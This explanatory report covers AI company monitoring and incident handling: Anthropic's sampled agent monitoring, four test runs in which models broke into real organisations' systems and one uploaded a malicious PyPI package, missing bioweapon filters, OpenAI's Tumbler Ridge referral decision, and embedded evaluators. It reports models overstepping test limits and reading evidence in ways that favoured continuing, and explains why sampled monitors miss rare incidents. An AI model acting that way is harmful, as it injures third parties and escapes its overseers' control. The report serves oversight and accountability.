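Anthropic has published the most about daily monitoring, in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) summarises how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its own staff use. An automated monitor covers roughly half of the text these agents process, and a second stage removes false alarms. Researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems then review about 50 agent runs a week by hand.

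If each run took half an hour, review would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The figure is weak evidence of how many problems there are, because it depends on how strictly the second stage filters. Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents.

Google has shared some information about its internal monitoring with outsiders. It took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot exercise on the risks of agents inside AI companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the non-profit evaluator METR describes the exercise. Microsoft did not take part, and its framework does not describe a team that watches its internal agents.

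### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by giving them a fictional target. In 2026 it discovered that some models had instead broken into the systems of real organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
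| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 test runs and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations, but cannot reach one of them |
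| 30 July | It publishes an account of the three incidents |
| August | It finds the January incident while collecting records for METR |
| 9 September | It discloses the fourth incident and revises its explanation of the others |

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking, but it started only because a competitor had disclosed a similar problem. By then, at least one of the three incidents was about three months old, and the January incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company reached had detected the activity.

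In one of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour. That was the only outside check to respond at the time, and it did not lead anyone to trace the package to the test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the reason for the delay fairly clear. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. Sampling works well for faults that recur often, but it can easily miss a single break-in, which can do serious harm.

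Even the full review missed an incident, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of a connection and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's September assessment, this wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

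Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

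By then Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. The company later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that it could have handled the letter better. A company that has to report within days will often be wrong about causes. It can limit the damage by reporting facts separately from suspicions, as on the recruiter's form.

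It is uncertain whether Anthropic had to tell a regulator. If the break-ins counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, its five-day deadline for reporting them ended on 29 July, the day before it told the public. SB 53 probably didn't apply, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. The July account mentions that Anthropic informed Irregular, the victims and PyPI, but doesn't mention any authority.

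The company has since added an automated check for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to run a similar monitor.

In a separate problem with training exercises, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use longer. By spring 2026 the company was creating exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises and returned them to use only after repairing them. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

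In another, longer safeguard failure, filters meant to stop the models from helping to build biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Planting harmless test requests that should trigger the filters, like the planted errors for recruiters, could have exposed this within days, because the requests would have gone through.

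### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, and then took her own life. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its abuse detection had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

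The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Summaries of its report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026) says the employees themselves decided against alerting the police.

OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet this threshold. The company says it is cautious because an unnecessary police visit can be distressing.

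That concern is legitimate, because a lower threshold would affect many harmless people. Suppose staff review 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and 5 of the users later attack someone. If a lower threshold led to 2,000 referrals, including 4 of the attackers, the police would also investigate 1,996 people who would never have hurt anyone. But the company could have asked the police or a threat assessment specialist to help judge the uncertain cases, although a rule that allows only a referral or a ban leaves little room for that.

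The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack and did not mention the company's concerns about the shooter's account. OpenAI asked the province for a police contact one day later. The representatives may not have known what the abuse team knew, but a company can prevent this by telling everyone who meets officials about open cases.

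The company later found that the shooter had opened a second account. It has changed its procedures, and an executive said it would now refer the original account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

Nobody at Anthropic had seen the break-ins, but staff at OpenAI saw the warning and took it seriously enough to debate it. More monitoring would have added little there, because what mattered was the reporting threshold OpenAI had set for itself. The EU's Code and SB 53 were not yet in force in June 2025. Both require reports about incidents involving a model, so they might not cover a user's threatening messages anyway. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for AI companies.

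### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. METR's staff then checked the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards.

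Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contains examples Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld some weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is sensible, but it means outsiders who read only the public version will tend to overrate the monitoring.

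Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic did remove information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed, and whether any findings depended heavily on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended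 them by saying the details could help others to speed up too.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises or systems for longer periods. The terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
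| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | It needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

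METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

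Six people may still be too few to review everything an employee can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with that material, and some of it to go unreviewed.

An earlier investigation at OpenAI had this problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

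In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

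The rules on talking to employees may matter most for finding problems that OpenAI has missed. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

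Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads an alert at weekends. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or the logs show it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but an engineer who knows that the company will see the claim may not mention the alert.

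Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including those on at least one model that only OpenAI uses. The public report will cover only released models, not those that only OpenAI's own staff can watch.
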